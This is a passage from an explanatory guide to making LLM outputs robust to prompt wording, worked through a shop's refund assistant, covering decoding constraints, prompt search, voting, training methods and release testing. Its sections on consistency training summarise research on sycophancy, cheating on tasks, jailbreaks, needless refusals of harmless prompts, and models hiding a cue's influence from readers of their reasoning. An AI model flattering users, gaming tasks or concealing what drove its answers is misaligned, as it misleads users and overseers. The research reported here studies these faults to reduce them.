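| Writing code | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 → 84.7 | 11.8 → 8.4 |
| Maths | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 |
| Health questions | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |

The answers varied less in all six tasks but got worse in two. The 40.7% cut in "variance" that the paper highlights for code is actually a cut in the standard deviation of Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

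Some of the stability comes from narrowing the request. In the paper's example, the agent turns a request for a Python function that sorts a list into a request for one that uses QuickSort, a particular sorting method. The answers become more alike, but a user who wanted the simplest working code gets something else. The shop can narrow its own system prompt because it sets the refund policy, but it shouldn't let an agent narrow what customers ask. A prompt is too specific if the assistant stops responding to facts that matter, for example by refusing everyone who gives an approximate date.

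### Worked examples

Including a few sample messages in the prompt, each with the correct decision line, shows the model the format and how to decide borderline cases. The examples make every prompt longer, and their benefit is uncertain. In the GenCtrl experiments, five examples greatly widened the range of formality that small models could reach, but this doesn't show that examples keep the output steady when the prompt is reworded.

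Romanou and colleagues ran their open-weight models with and without examples in the prompt. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points without examples and 27.3 with them, but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's by 6.7 points without examples and 4.2 with them. The most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 0.6 points without examples and 3.2 with them. Replies that the scoring program could not read probably contributed to these losses, but nothing in these results suggests that examples reliably protect against rewording.

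Examples can also introduce bias. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* describes how models tend to favour the most common answer among the examples, or the last one. The shop should include "yes", "no" and "ask" equally often, then shuffle the examples and rerun its test. If the decisions change, the order is affecting them.

### Rewriting the customer's message

The shop could use one model call to correct the spelling in a customer's request and restate it in a standard form, and a second to make the decision. The evidence that this would help is indirect. When Romanou and colleagues tested machine-written paraphrases of questions, GPT-5 scored lower on them than on the originals, but two Llama 3.1 models scored about two to three points higher, perhaps because the language was more standard. The original questions were already clean, so the results don't show whether rewriting can fix a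 badly typed one.

Repairing a message may help most when it has several faults. *Brittlebench* applied two changes, one after the other, to MMLU questions, and some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45 points. The second change rarely offset the effect of the first. Testing one fault at a time may therefore understate the harm when a customer misspells some words and omits others.

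The rewriter might change the facts. If it turns "about a month ago" into "30 days ago", the right decision changes from "ask" to "yes", and the second call can't detect the error from the rewritten message alone. To guard against this, the shop can pass on the original message alongside the new one and have a program flag any number that appears in only one of them. Rewriting also means the shop has to pay for an extra call and the customer has to wait for it.

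### Fixing the form of the output

Constrained decoding makes the model output the label "decision" followed by "yes", "no" or "ask", as the payment program requires. Before the model picks each token, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to one.

Suppose the model is about to write the decision for a customer who deserves a refund:

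| Next word | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| "approved" | 45% | 0% |
| "no" | 30% | 55% |
| "yes" | 25% | 45% |

The model gave a refund more probability than a refusal, but that probability was split between two words, so greedy decoding under the constraint picks "no". Without the constraint, the program would have failed to read "approved" and an employee could have corrected the error. Instead, the customer gets a correctly formatted refusal. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which concerns small models, calls this outcome "wrong answer, valid schema". The shop could avoid it here by allowing "approved" as a value.

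*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct, readable answer if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits the right answer. At each step, the software divides the probability of the right token by the total probability of all permitted tokens. That total is at most one, so the division cannot lower the right token's probability. In the example, the chance of "yes" under sampling rises from 25% to 45%. The theorem counts "approved" as an error from the start, so it does not capture the change from an obvious failure to a hidden one.

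In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, limiting the answer to plausible values improved results more consistently than enforcing the format alone, with gains of up to 17.4%. Most of this evidence comes from a puzzle in which models join the last letters of several names, and the software could require exactly four or eight letters. The shop's three permitted values are the same kind of constraint.

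### What a fixed format costs

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested whether requiring a format makes answers worse. They gave ten models science, maths and logic questions, and asked for answers in free text or in one of four formats, including JSON. The table shows the averages for the six open-weight models, which have 3 to 32 billion parameters.

| | Valid format | Accuracy |
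|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss appeared once the prompt requested a format. About a quarter of the answers that were right in free text became wrong in a structured reply. Accuracy fell by only about four to six points, so many other answers must have gone from wrong to right, though some of these changes may be random variation between runs. Asking for LaTeX, a markup language for documents, also lowered the judged quality of writing by 5 to 16 points, and removing the markup before judging made little difference.

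Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for a format. But when the software forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer maths questions in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem. This did not happen with JSON.

The two studies' results on masking seem to conflict. It helped in one and lowered scores by a further 1.6 points on average in the other, probably partly because the studies scored replies differently. When a reply had an invalid format, Lee and colleagues still searched it for the answer, while Nguyen and colleagues marked it wrong. The stricter rule is closer to the shop's situation, because a payment program can't search an invalid reply for the answer.

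Both studies support letting the model reason freely and format its answer afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons, doing this in two calls improved accuracy significantly in 42 and worsened it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a single-call version that begins masking after the reasoning ends, which added fewer than 15 tokens.

Separating reasoning from answer extraction may also reduce sensitivity to wording. On the letter puzzle, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B had a standard deviation of 27 to 28 points across prompts when the models reasoned inside a JSON field. The standard deviation was below 3 points when they reasoned first and a second call extracted the answer. Qwen3-8B showed no benefit, and the JSON figures are based on only three prompts, so one bad prompt could account for much of the variation.

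The shop can have the assistant write its message to the customer first and constrain only the decision line at the end. If more replies are readable but fewer decisions are right, the constraint is hiding errors.

### Asking first, or reasoning longer

When a message lacks a necessary fact, the assistant should ask for it. In the investment study by Bakshi and colleagues, asking a question almost eliminated changes in advice after a client's mistake. The customer has to send an extra message. The method has failed if the assistant asks for a date she has already given.

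More reasoning can help when the model has the facts but uses them badly. Romanou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on 83,870 questions. Reasoning corrected 3,413 answers and made 1,454 correct ones wrong. But damaged text did almost as much harm with reasoning as without it.

Romanou and colleagues think reasoning helps only if the damaged prompt hasn't also damaged the reasoning. They had GPT-5 grade the reasoning out of 100. Damaged prompts lowered the grade by two or three points, and correct answers tended to have higher grades. The association between grades and correct answers is weak evidence, because the grader was given the correct answer and could have marked down any reasoning that led to a different one.

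Longer reasoning takes more time and tokens and can make results worse. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, turning on extended thinking for structured replies improved results in 43 of 72 comparisons but worsened them in 11. Forcing replies to open with "Let's think step by step" usually helped the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of competition maths problems by 6.6%. If replies get longer but answers still disagree just as often across prompt wordings, the operator is paying for extra tokens without reducing variation.

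### Searching for a robust prompt

A program can try far more prompts than an employee can. Most such programs pick the prompt with the best average score, which may be the wrong choice. Suppose prompt A gives the right decision for 96% of messages in each of four styles but for only 70% in a fifth style, hurried and misspelt, while prompt B gives the right decision for 89% in all five. A has the higher average, 90.8%, but its accuracy in its worst style is 19 percentage points lower than B's.

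Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, describe a search, called TARE, that judges prompts by their worst paraphrase:

1. Paraphrase the current prompt several times and find the version that performs worst.
2. Show a language model the prompt and its worst paraphrase, and have it propose improvements.
3. Paraphrase each proposal too, and keep the one whose worst paraphrase performs best.
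4. Accept the new prompt only if its worst paraphrase also does better on separate examples.

The resulting prompts reportedly keep their accuracy under paraphrasing better than those from searches that consider only accuracy. A variant of the method learns which parts of a prompt are sensitive, such as the rule about the output format, and rewords those parts less. This makes the search more efficient, but it also makes the test easier to pass, because it avoids the changes most likely to do harm.

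Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, put stability directly into the score. Their search maximises

w₁ × accuracy − w₂ × flip rate

where the flip rate is the share of answers that change when the prompt is paraphrased. With both weights at 0.5, a prompt with 92% accuracy and 10% flips scores 0.41, and one with 90% accuracy and 4% flips scores 0.43, so the steadier prompt wins. On two tasks with medical records, this reduced the flip rate across tasks and models, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy. The test sets had only 100 to 200 examples each.

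Both methods reword the instructions, which suits a hospital where several teams adapt the same prompt. The shop sends the same system prompt every time, and only its customers' messages vary, so it should keep each candidate prompt fixed and judge it by its worst result across the customers' wordings. *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust* (2024) found that automatically generated prompts were vulnerable to such changes in the input, and proposed a prompt search that takes these changes into account.

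Each round tests five prompts, the current one and four new ones, on 40 requests in five wordings each. That takes 1,000 replies per round, or 10,000 for ten rounds. The search has overfitted if scores keep rising on those requests but not on the 20 that the shop set aside. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports that a single template is rarely the best or the worst for every example, which limits even a good search.

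### Moving a tuned prompt to another model

A search adjusts the prompt to one model's mistakes, so the result may not help a model that makes different ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) applied system prompts tuned for one model to others, on a test of whether one text follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and about one answer in ten differed from the one the same model gave with its usual prompt.

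A prompt that greatly improves one model's performance may not help other models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt with the largest gain on its own model made five other models perform worse, while a prompt tuned for a different model helped all seven others. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually still helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, though generally by less, and in a few cases did worse than the original prompt.

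One explanation is that a tuned prompt mixes information about the task, which can help any model, with phrasing or layout that happens to suit one. *APO-DD* (2026), a paper on untangling overlapping conversations, fits this explanation. When prompts tuned for Qwen3.5-9B were moved to Gemma-4-12B, the tuned task instructions still matched or beat the original, but a tuned chat layout did worse than the original in most settings.

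Prompts can transfer well between models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the worked examples in prompts and found that the shortened prompts usually worked on other models too, although one model's failed on all five others. But *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work that found only weak agreement between models on which prompts were best (0.24, where 1 is complete agreement). Since nobody can tell in advance which prompts will transfer, the shop needs to rerun its test on any new model.

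### Correcting a preference for one answer

Some models are biased towards certain answers regardless of the question. Contextual calibration, a method from 2021, estimates this bias by giving the model an input without content, such as "N/A", and then adjusts the answer probabilities for real inputs to cancel it out.

Suppose the model assigns "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30% when the input is "N/A", and 60% and 40% when the input is a real message. Dividing the message's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.86 and 1.33, which rescale to 39% and 61%, so the decision changes from "yes" to "no".

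This makes sense only if both answers should be equally likely when there is no information. For the shop, the right response to "N/A" is "ask", so the test reveals little about refunds. Batch calibration, described in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, instead estimates the preference from the model's average predictions over a batch of real inputs. But if 70% of the shop's customers are within the 30 days, a model that says yes 70% of the time may be right, and cancelling that preference would make it wrongly refuse some refunds.

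Calibration adds little computing time, but it needs access to the model's probabilities and a new estimate for each task. The shop should count wrong refusals and wrong refunds before and after calibration, using messages with known answers, because a fall in one may be offset by an equal rise in the other.

### Combining answers over several wordings

The operator can also send the same request in several wordings and take the most common answer. Suppose each of five wordings gives the right decision 80% of the time, there are two possible answers, and errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three wordings are:

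- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 32.8%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0%
- exactly three: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%

The total is 94.2%. But errors are rarely independent, because a request that is hard in one wording is often hard in the others.

| How the errors fall | One wording | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently on every request | 80% | 94% |
| All wordings fail on a tenth of requests, independent errors on the rest | 80% | 89% |
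| 95% right on three quarters of requests, 35% right on the rest | 80% | 81% |
| All wordings fail on the same fifth of requests | 80% | 80% |

In the third row, voting lowers accuracy on the hard requests from 35% for each wording to 24% for the majority answer. This loss cancels most of the gain on the easy requests.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated ones is worth:

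effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, five votes are worth about 2.3 and eight about 2.6. The paper tried to lower the correlation in competition maths by giving each voter a different strategy, such as working backwards. It did not help. Prompt changes moved the score by about two points at most, while a better model added eight.

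Different models can share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. One model's answers to five wordings of a prompt probably share even more errors.

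Voting makes answers more repeatable. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) had a model label texts under several wordings of the instructions and combined the labels by voting. Agreement rose with the number of wordings and reached 0.95 with ten, but the paper warns that voting does not necessarily improve correctness.

Using five wordings also requires five times as many calls. The shop might use them only for expensive orders, and involve an employee when the vote is split. This catches many decisions that depend on phrasing, but not requests where all five wordings lead to the same mistake.

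## Reducing variation by training

An operator that can change a model's weights can try to train the model to be less sensitive to wording, instead of applying a remedy to every message. The main methods differ in what they add to ordinary training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh (July 2026), compares them on the same data.

Sadrieh trained Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new kinds of task, new questions and new wordings. Each dataset had 4 to 15 human-written templates. Sadrieh scored the models with Rouge-L, which ranges from 0 to 1. Each training run took six to ten hours, using one high-end GPU for the small models and four GPUs for the 8B models.

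### Many wordings of each instruction

Ordinary fine-tuning puts every question from a dataset into a single template and trains the model to produce the right answer. It minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens of the right answer, where p is the probability the model gives each token. A token with a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the sum, and one with 20% adds 1.61.

*PAFT* (2025) builds a collection of differently worded candidate prompts and switches between them during training, using each for a fixed number of steps. Sadrieh tested whether this is the best schedule. A model learns from small batches of examples, and a schedule can use one template per batch, as PAFT does, shuffle all templates and questions at random, or put every version of a question in the same batch.

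Among these three schedules, random shuffling gave the highest average score on three of the four models, 1.4 to 2.6 points above training on a single template. On Llama3.2-1B, one template per batch did better, gaining 5.9 points compared with 4.1 for random shuffling. Putting all versions of a question together tended to do worst. But random shuffling did not reliably make the answers to individual questions steadier. A shop that trained its assistant this way might see more correct refund decisions overall, but the decision a customer received could still depend on how she phrased her request.

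*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same four models, rates one template per batch as the most reliable way to raise the score with the worst template. On Llama3.2-1B, it raised that score from 0.210 to 0.363. But on Llama3.1-8B, several methods that used many templates significantly lowered the worst score. The thesis recommends random shuffling and the paper recommends trying either schedule first, so the choice between them probably matters less than using many templates at all.

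Adding more templates helped, though each addition helped less than the one before. Picking good templates was much harder. Sadrieh looked for the best single template for each dataset, and it was the same for both small models on only about 30% of the datasets. The shop should therefore collect more wordings from customers rather than look for an ideal one.

### Penalising different answers

*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024), or PPCL, adds a penalty when two versions of a prompt lead to different output probabilities. With p and q as the two sets of probabilities and m as their average, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

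JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q ln(q / m)

where each sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when p and q are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when they have no token in common. Suppose one wording gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and another gives each 50%. The average is 70% and 30%, and the divergence is 0.10. Training minimises

cross-entropy + λ × JS

with λ setting the weight of the penalty. For paraphrases, PPCL first averages the probabilities over all the tokens of the answer, because comparing two answers token by token is too strict.

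In Sadrieh's comparison, PPCL did best on every measure with Llama3.1-8B. On the two Qwen models, it had the highest variation of any method and did worse than one of the single-template baselines. On new questions from the training tasks, PPCL brought the two Llama models' output probabilities across different wordings closer together than any other method did, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks with new templates. This suggests that PPCL made outputs more consistent across the wordings used in training, which training on many templates had already mostly achieved without a penalty term.

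### Drawing representations together

*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024), or CoIN, works on the model's internal representations. For each prompt it takes an equivalent prompt and some prompts that look similar but call for a different answer. It then adds this term to the cross-entropy, up to a weight:

−ln [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the prompt and its equivalent, s⁻ is its similarity to each of the others, and τ is a constant, 0.05 in Sadrieh's runs. If the equivalent prompt has a similarity of 0.9 and two others have 0.8, the fraction is 79% and the penalty is 0.24. Training can lower the penalty by pulling the equivalents together or pushing the others away from them. For the shop, training should move "refund" and "money back" after 20 days closer together, and move "refund" after 20 days away from "refund" after 40 days.

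CoIN made the representations of equivalent prompts more similar, as intended, but mainly at the token where it compares them, which is the last token of the correct answer. The model sees that token during training but not when it responds to a user. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that, at that token, equivalent prompts were closer to each other than to other prompts by 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for any other method. Hardly any of this advantage remained at the end of the prompt, where the model has to start its own answer.

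Sadrieh tried to fix this by moving the penalty to the last token of the prompt. The representations separated as intended, by 0.61 on both small models, but the answers didn't become steadier, and the average score on Qwen3-0.6B fell by 4.4 points. Similar representations correlate with steady answers, but this result suggests that training a model to produce them isn't enough to make its answers steadier. The result doesn't contradict Liu and Chu's patching experiment, which made two representations identical while the model ran, because CoIN only makes them relatively similar, at one position in the last layer.

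### Opposing updates

After each batch, training changes every weight by a small amount. Suppose training on each of three wordings of a question separately would change the same weight by +0.5, +0.4 and −0.6. Ordinary training averages these changes and moves the weight by +0.1, so they mostly cancel out.

Sadrieh borrowed a solution from work on merging separately trained models. Prompt-TIES computes the update for each wording separately and combines them in three steps:

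1. In each update, set the smallest 20% of the entries to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the entries and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average only the entries that have this sign.

If trimming removes none of the three numbers in the example, their total is +0.3, so the sign is positive. Prompt-TIES then ignores the −0.6 and averages +0.5 and +0.4 to get +0.45. Prompt-DARE drops 20% of the entries at random instead of the smallest ones, divides the rest by 0.8 to compensate, and then follows the same steps.

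In Llama3.2-1B, at least two wordings produced opposite changes to 57% of the weights. This figure overstates the conflict because it counts even tiny disagreements and rises with the number of wordings. If the signs were random, at least two of five wordings would disagree on 94% of the weights (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵), so the updates agree far more than chance would predict. Averaging shrank the update by about a fifth, which is a better guide to how much the disagreement hinders training.

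On the two small models, both merging methods roughly halved the variance of scores across wordings of the same question. A variance of 0.12 corresponds to answering every question correctly in six of seven wordings, and 0.06 to answering correctly in 15 of 16. On Qwen3-0.6B the merging methods also had the best average score, but on Llama3.2-1B they reduced accuracy somewhat.

The measure makes them look slightly better than they are. To avoid rewarding consistent failure, it covers only questions that a model gets right in at least one wording. But if training makes a model always fail a question it used to get right in some wordings, that question drops out and the variance falls. Sadrieh inspected six unstable questions from a reasoning test and found that Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template on four of them, though one of those four answers was wrong.

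The advantage disappeared on the two 8B models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, a cheaper technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and suspects that merging weight by weight works poorly with LoRA. Model size could also be the cause, since both large models used LoRA and neither small one did. This matters to a shop, which would probably train a large model with a cheap technique.

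Merging also did little for the worst template. Sadrieh explains this with a measure of how far the best and worst wordings depend on the question:

1 − (gap between the best and worst template's average) / (average gap within a question)

In the earlier example of four questions in five wordings, every wording scored 50%, so the gap between averages was zero and the measure would be 100%. The measure averaged 54% in the thesis and exceeded 70% on two of the test's datasets. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates were bad for nearly every question, and merging didn't have the lowest variance there. The 54% compares only the best and worst results, so it isn't a share of variance, as the brittleness score is.

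No method came close to solving the problem. Across methods, the average gap between the best and worst template was still 34% of the average score on Llama3.1-8B and 57% on Llama3.2-1B. Some of this gap comes from the form of the answers, because it narrowed when Sadrieh checked only which of the permitted answers the model gave the highest probability. The same issue arises in the dispute over whether to score answers with fixed rules or LLM judges. The results also come from short answers and from base models not yet trained to follow instructions, while a shop would normally start from a model with that training.

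### Consistency training against sycophancy

A narrower approach trains the model to ignore one kind of detail. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used pairs of prompts: a clean question, and the same question with a cue that should make no difference, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer. They compared two methods:

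- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, records the model's own answer to the clean question and trains the model to give that answer when the cue is present.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to have the same internal representations with the cue as without it, at the tokens that end both prompts.

The idea for ACT came from patching. When the researchers replaced Gemma 2 2B's representations of the prompt at every layer with those from the clean question, the model avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

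The table shows how often the trained models avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, on MMLU questions.

| Model | Before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points. Gemini had less room to improve, and its gain from ACT was within the margin of error. BCT changed accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions by less than two points.

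Training a model on answers it did not write can make it less accurate. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for an earlier study, Gemini's ordinary accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Reusing old training answers after switching to a better model could do similar damage.

### Copying a wrong answer

Consistency training assumes that the clean answer is right. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it is wrong. They first trained models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, until the models also confirmed wrong ones, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Sycophancy fell in only a quarter of the 174 runs. ACT raised it by 18.8 points on average and BCT by 10.0, although the BCT result could be due to chance.

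The DeepMind results are consistent with this, because those models usually answered the clean questions well. Among the Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but had almost no net effect in the versions already trained to follow instructions. It also strongly reduced another fault, cheating on tasks to get a high score. Africa and Mani advise developers to correct sycophancy before consistency training and to test for faults again afterwards. The shop's refund policy determines the right decision, so the shop can correct the clean answers before it trains on them.

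BCT can also hide a cue's influence. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), Imran, Gupta and colleagues found that models trained with BCT mentioned the cue less often in their replies, even when it had still changed their answer. The clean answer doesn't mention a cue, so training on it penalises any mention. This would mislead someone who reads the model's reasoning to find out what influenced it.

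Their alternative trains only on how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a model picks the suggested answer in 40% of its replies with the cue and 5% without. Each reply to the prompt with the cue earns

−(rate with cue − rate without) × (1 or 0 − rate with cue)

with 1 for a reply that follows the cue and 0 for one that doesn't. Following the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and not following it earns +0.14. As the two rates converge, the rewards shrink to zero. Nothing in the formula concerns the rest of the reply.

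This method reduced sycophancy as much as BCT in Llama 3.1 8B and more than BCT in GPT-OSS-20B, when tested on five kinds of cue that were not in the training data. The models largely kept mentioning the cue. The method used 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it sampled 128 replies to each of the two versions of a question, or 16,384 in all. The shop could use the same idea to train its assistant to answer "yes" equally often however a question is worded, while leaving it free to vary its sentences.

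Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to new problems in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They found that BCT trained only on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a forbidden request, also reduced sycophancy. In another test, a user rejected Gemma-3-27B's answers up to 20 times in a row. BCT almost eliminated replies that resembled distress, while all three methods that worked on internal representations made them more common. Methods with the same aim can therefore behave differently on a new problem.

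### Steering internal activations

An operator can also change a model's internal activations without changing its weights. A common technique is to collect pairs of examples, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and average the differences between their activations. The operator then adds this average, a fixed list of numbers called a steering vector, to the model's activations each time it generates text.

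Steering works on average but not dependably. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for signs that predict how well steering would work, using Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had shown that steering worked well for some of these behaviours and hardly at all for others, and that it had the opposite of the intended effect on some questions.

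The best sign that a steering vector would work was close agreement among the differences between the paired examples. In a simplified case with three pairs, differences of +2, +2 and +2 along some direction have the same average as differences of +5, +4 and −3. A vector built from the first set should work for similar messages, while one built from the second could push messages like the third pair the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the examples with and without the behaviour formed clearly separate groups. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of this separation correlate with success across several model families, so an operator can check a vector before relying on it.

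Steering is itself sensitive to prompts. Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions for the same behaviour but worked about equally well overall. Vectors may also fail when the prompt differs from those used to build them, and strong steering can make the text worse.

A steering vector isn't designed to remove the effect of wording. In the earlier near tie between "refund" and "money back", adding one point to the score of "Yes" would give both customers their money, but it would also favour customers who are too late. The shop might use steering to make replies friendlier, but it shouldn't use it for refund decisions.

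### Ignoring differences that matter

The main danger of training a model to ignore wording is that it may also learn to ignore the facts in a message. A model that always answers "yes" has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of zero between its output distributions for different wordings. Only the cross-entropy term in the loss keeps training from producing such a model, and it does so poorly if nearly all the training messages call for a yes.

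Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much, and their jailbreak results show how training can blur the distinction between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a set of 105 harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, the share the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. They describe the effect on instruction-following as small, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. However, they chose test prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones and left out the harmless training examples that developers normally include to prevent needless refusals, so ordinary users would probably see fewer such refusals.

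For the shop, there are at least three ways this could go wrong:

- If every training example has a 30-day policy, the model may learn the number 30 and stop reading the system prompt. The shop can vary the limit in its training prompts and change the right answers to match.
- If the training set treats "a month ago" as equivalent to "30 days ago", the model learns to approve refunds where it should ask for the date.
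- If training against sycophancy teaches the model to disregard what customers believe, it may also disregard "I think I bought them 40 days ago", which contains the fact that decides the case.

A test for this needs two kinds of pairs that the shop has kept out of training. In one kind, only the wording changes and the decision should stay the same. In the other, as little as possible changes in the wording but the decision should change, as in the shop's list of requirements. A pair of the second kind counts as a success only if both decisions are right. The shop should run both tests before and after training. Suppose it has 200 pairs of each kind and gets these results:

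| | Same decision after rewording | Both decisions right when a fact changes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 93% |
| Trained version 1 | 97% | 92% |
| Trained version 2 | 99% | 71% |

Version 2 has the best score in the first column, but it has become much less responsive to facts. The one-point drop for version 1 is well within the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points for a score of 93% on 200 pairs. If no version passes both tests, the shop can reduce the weight of the consistency penalty or add new pairs with opposite answers to the training data.

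## Keeping behaviour constant after release

An operator has to decide whether its test results are good enough to launch, and decide again whenever any part of the system changes. It should write down the pass marks, like the requirements, before it sees any results. EU law sets no minimum score, even for high-risk systems, so each operator has to choose its own.

### Three kinds of pass mark

The refund assistant needs at least three:

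- Average: it makes the right decision on at least 95% of all test messages.
- Worst wording: it makes the right decision on at least 90% of the messages of each kind, including misspelt ones.
- Never: it doesn't refund more than the customer paid or reveal another customer's address.

A test score only estimates how the assistant will do with customers. If the assistant gets 194 of 200 messages right (97%), its true failure rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the shop can't be sure that the assistant meets the first mark. If it gets 388 of 400 right (also 97%), the upper limit on its failure rate falls to just below 5%.

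A good assistant can miss the mark for the worst wording by chance. If its true accuracy is 93% for each of six kinds of wording, and the shop tests 100 messages of each kind, there is a more than 40% chance that at least one kind will score below 90%. The shop should test that kind again on new messages before it rejects the assistant.

### Success every time

If an assistant does a task correctly 90% of the time, it will succeed in all of eight independent attempts only 43% of the time (0.9^8). To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to be right 98.7% of the time.

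The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of failing. If all the failures occur on the same tenth of tasks, the other nine tenths succeed every time.

| | One attempt | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 90% of tasks always succeed and 10% always fail | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Researchers call the middle measure pass@k and the last one pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight programs and keep one that works. The shop needs pass^k, because its customer acts on the first reply she gets.

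### Failures that must never occur

Suppose the shop runs 300 independent trials and the assistant never refunds too much. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

If there are no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 473 trials instead of about 300.

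A shop with 10,000 refund requests a month could stay within the 1% limit and still issue almost 100 excessive refunds a month. No practical test can show that a failure will never occur, so the shop should block excessive refunds outside the model. The payment program can reject any amount above the price on the order, whatever the assistant writes.

### Why 300 runs are not always 300 trials

Suppose the assistant always fails on 5% of wordings and never on the others. If the shop picks one wording at random and runs it 300 times, it has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. If it instead runs 300 randomly chosen wordings once each, that chance falls to about one in five million (0.95^300).

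Running one prompt many times can show that its wording rarely fails, but it counts as only one test of how the assistant handles different wordings, because every run shares the strengths and flaws of that wording.

A test with 60 requests in five wordings each falls between these extremes. The formula for correlated votes also works here. If failures on the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 replies are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 136 independent trials, and a result with no failures puts the failure rate below about 2.2%. But the correlation can't be estimated from a test without failures, so the cautious choice is to count the 60 requests as 60 trials, which gives a limit of about 5%.

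The limit also applies only to messages like those in the test. It doesn't cover customers who deliberately try to trick the assistant, unless the shop included their messages in the test.

### Testing every change

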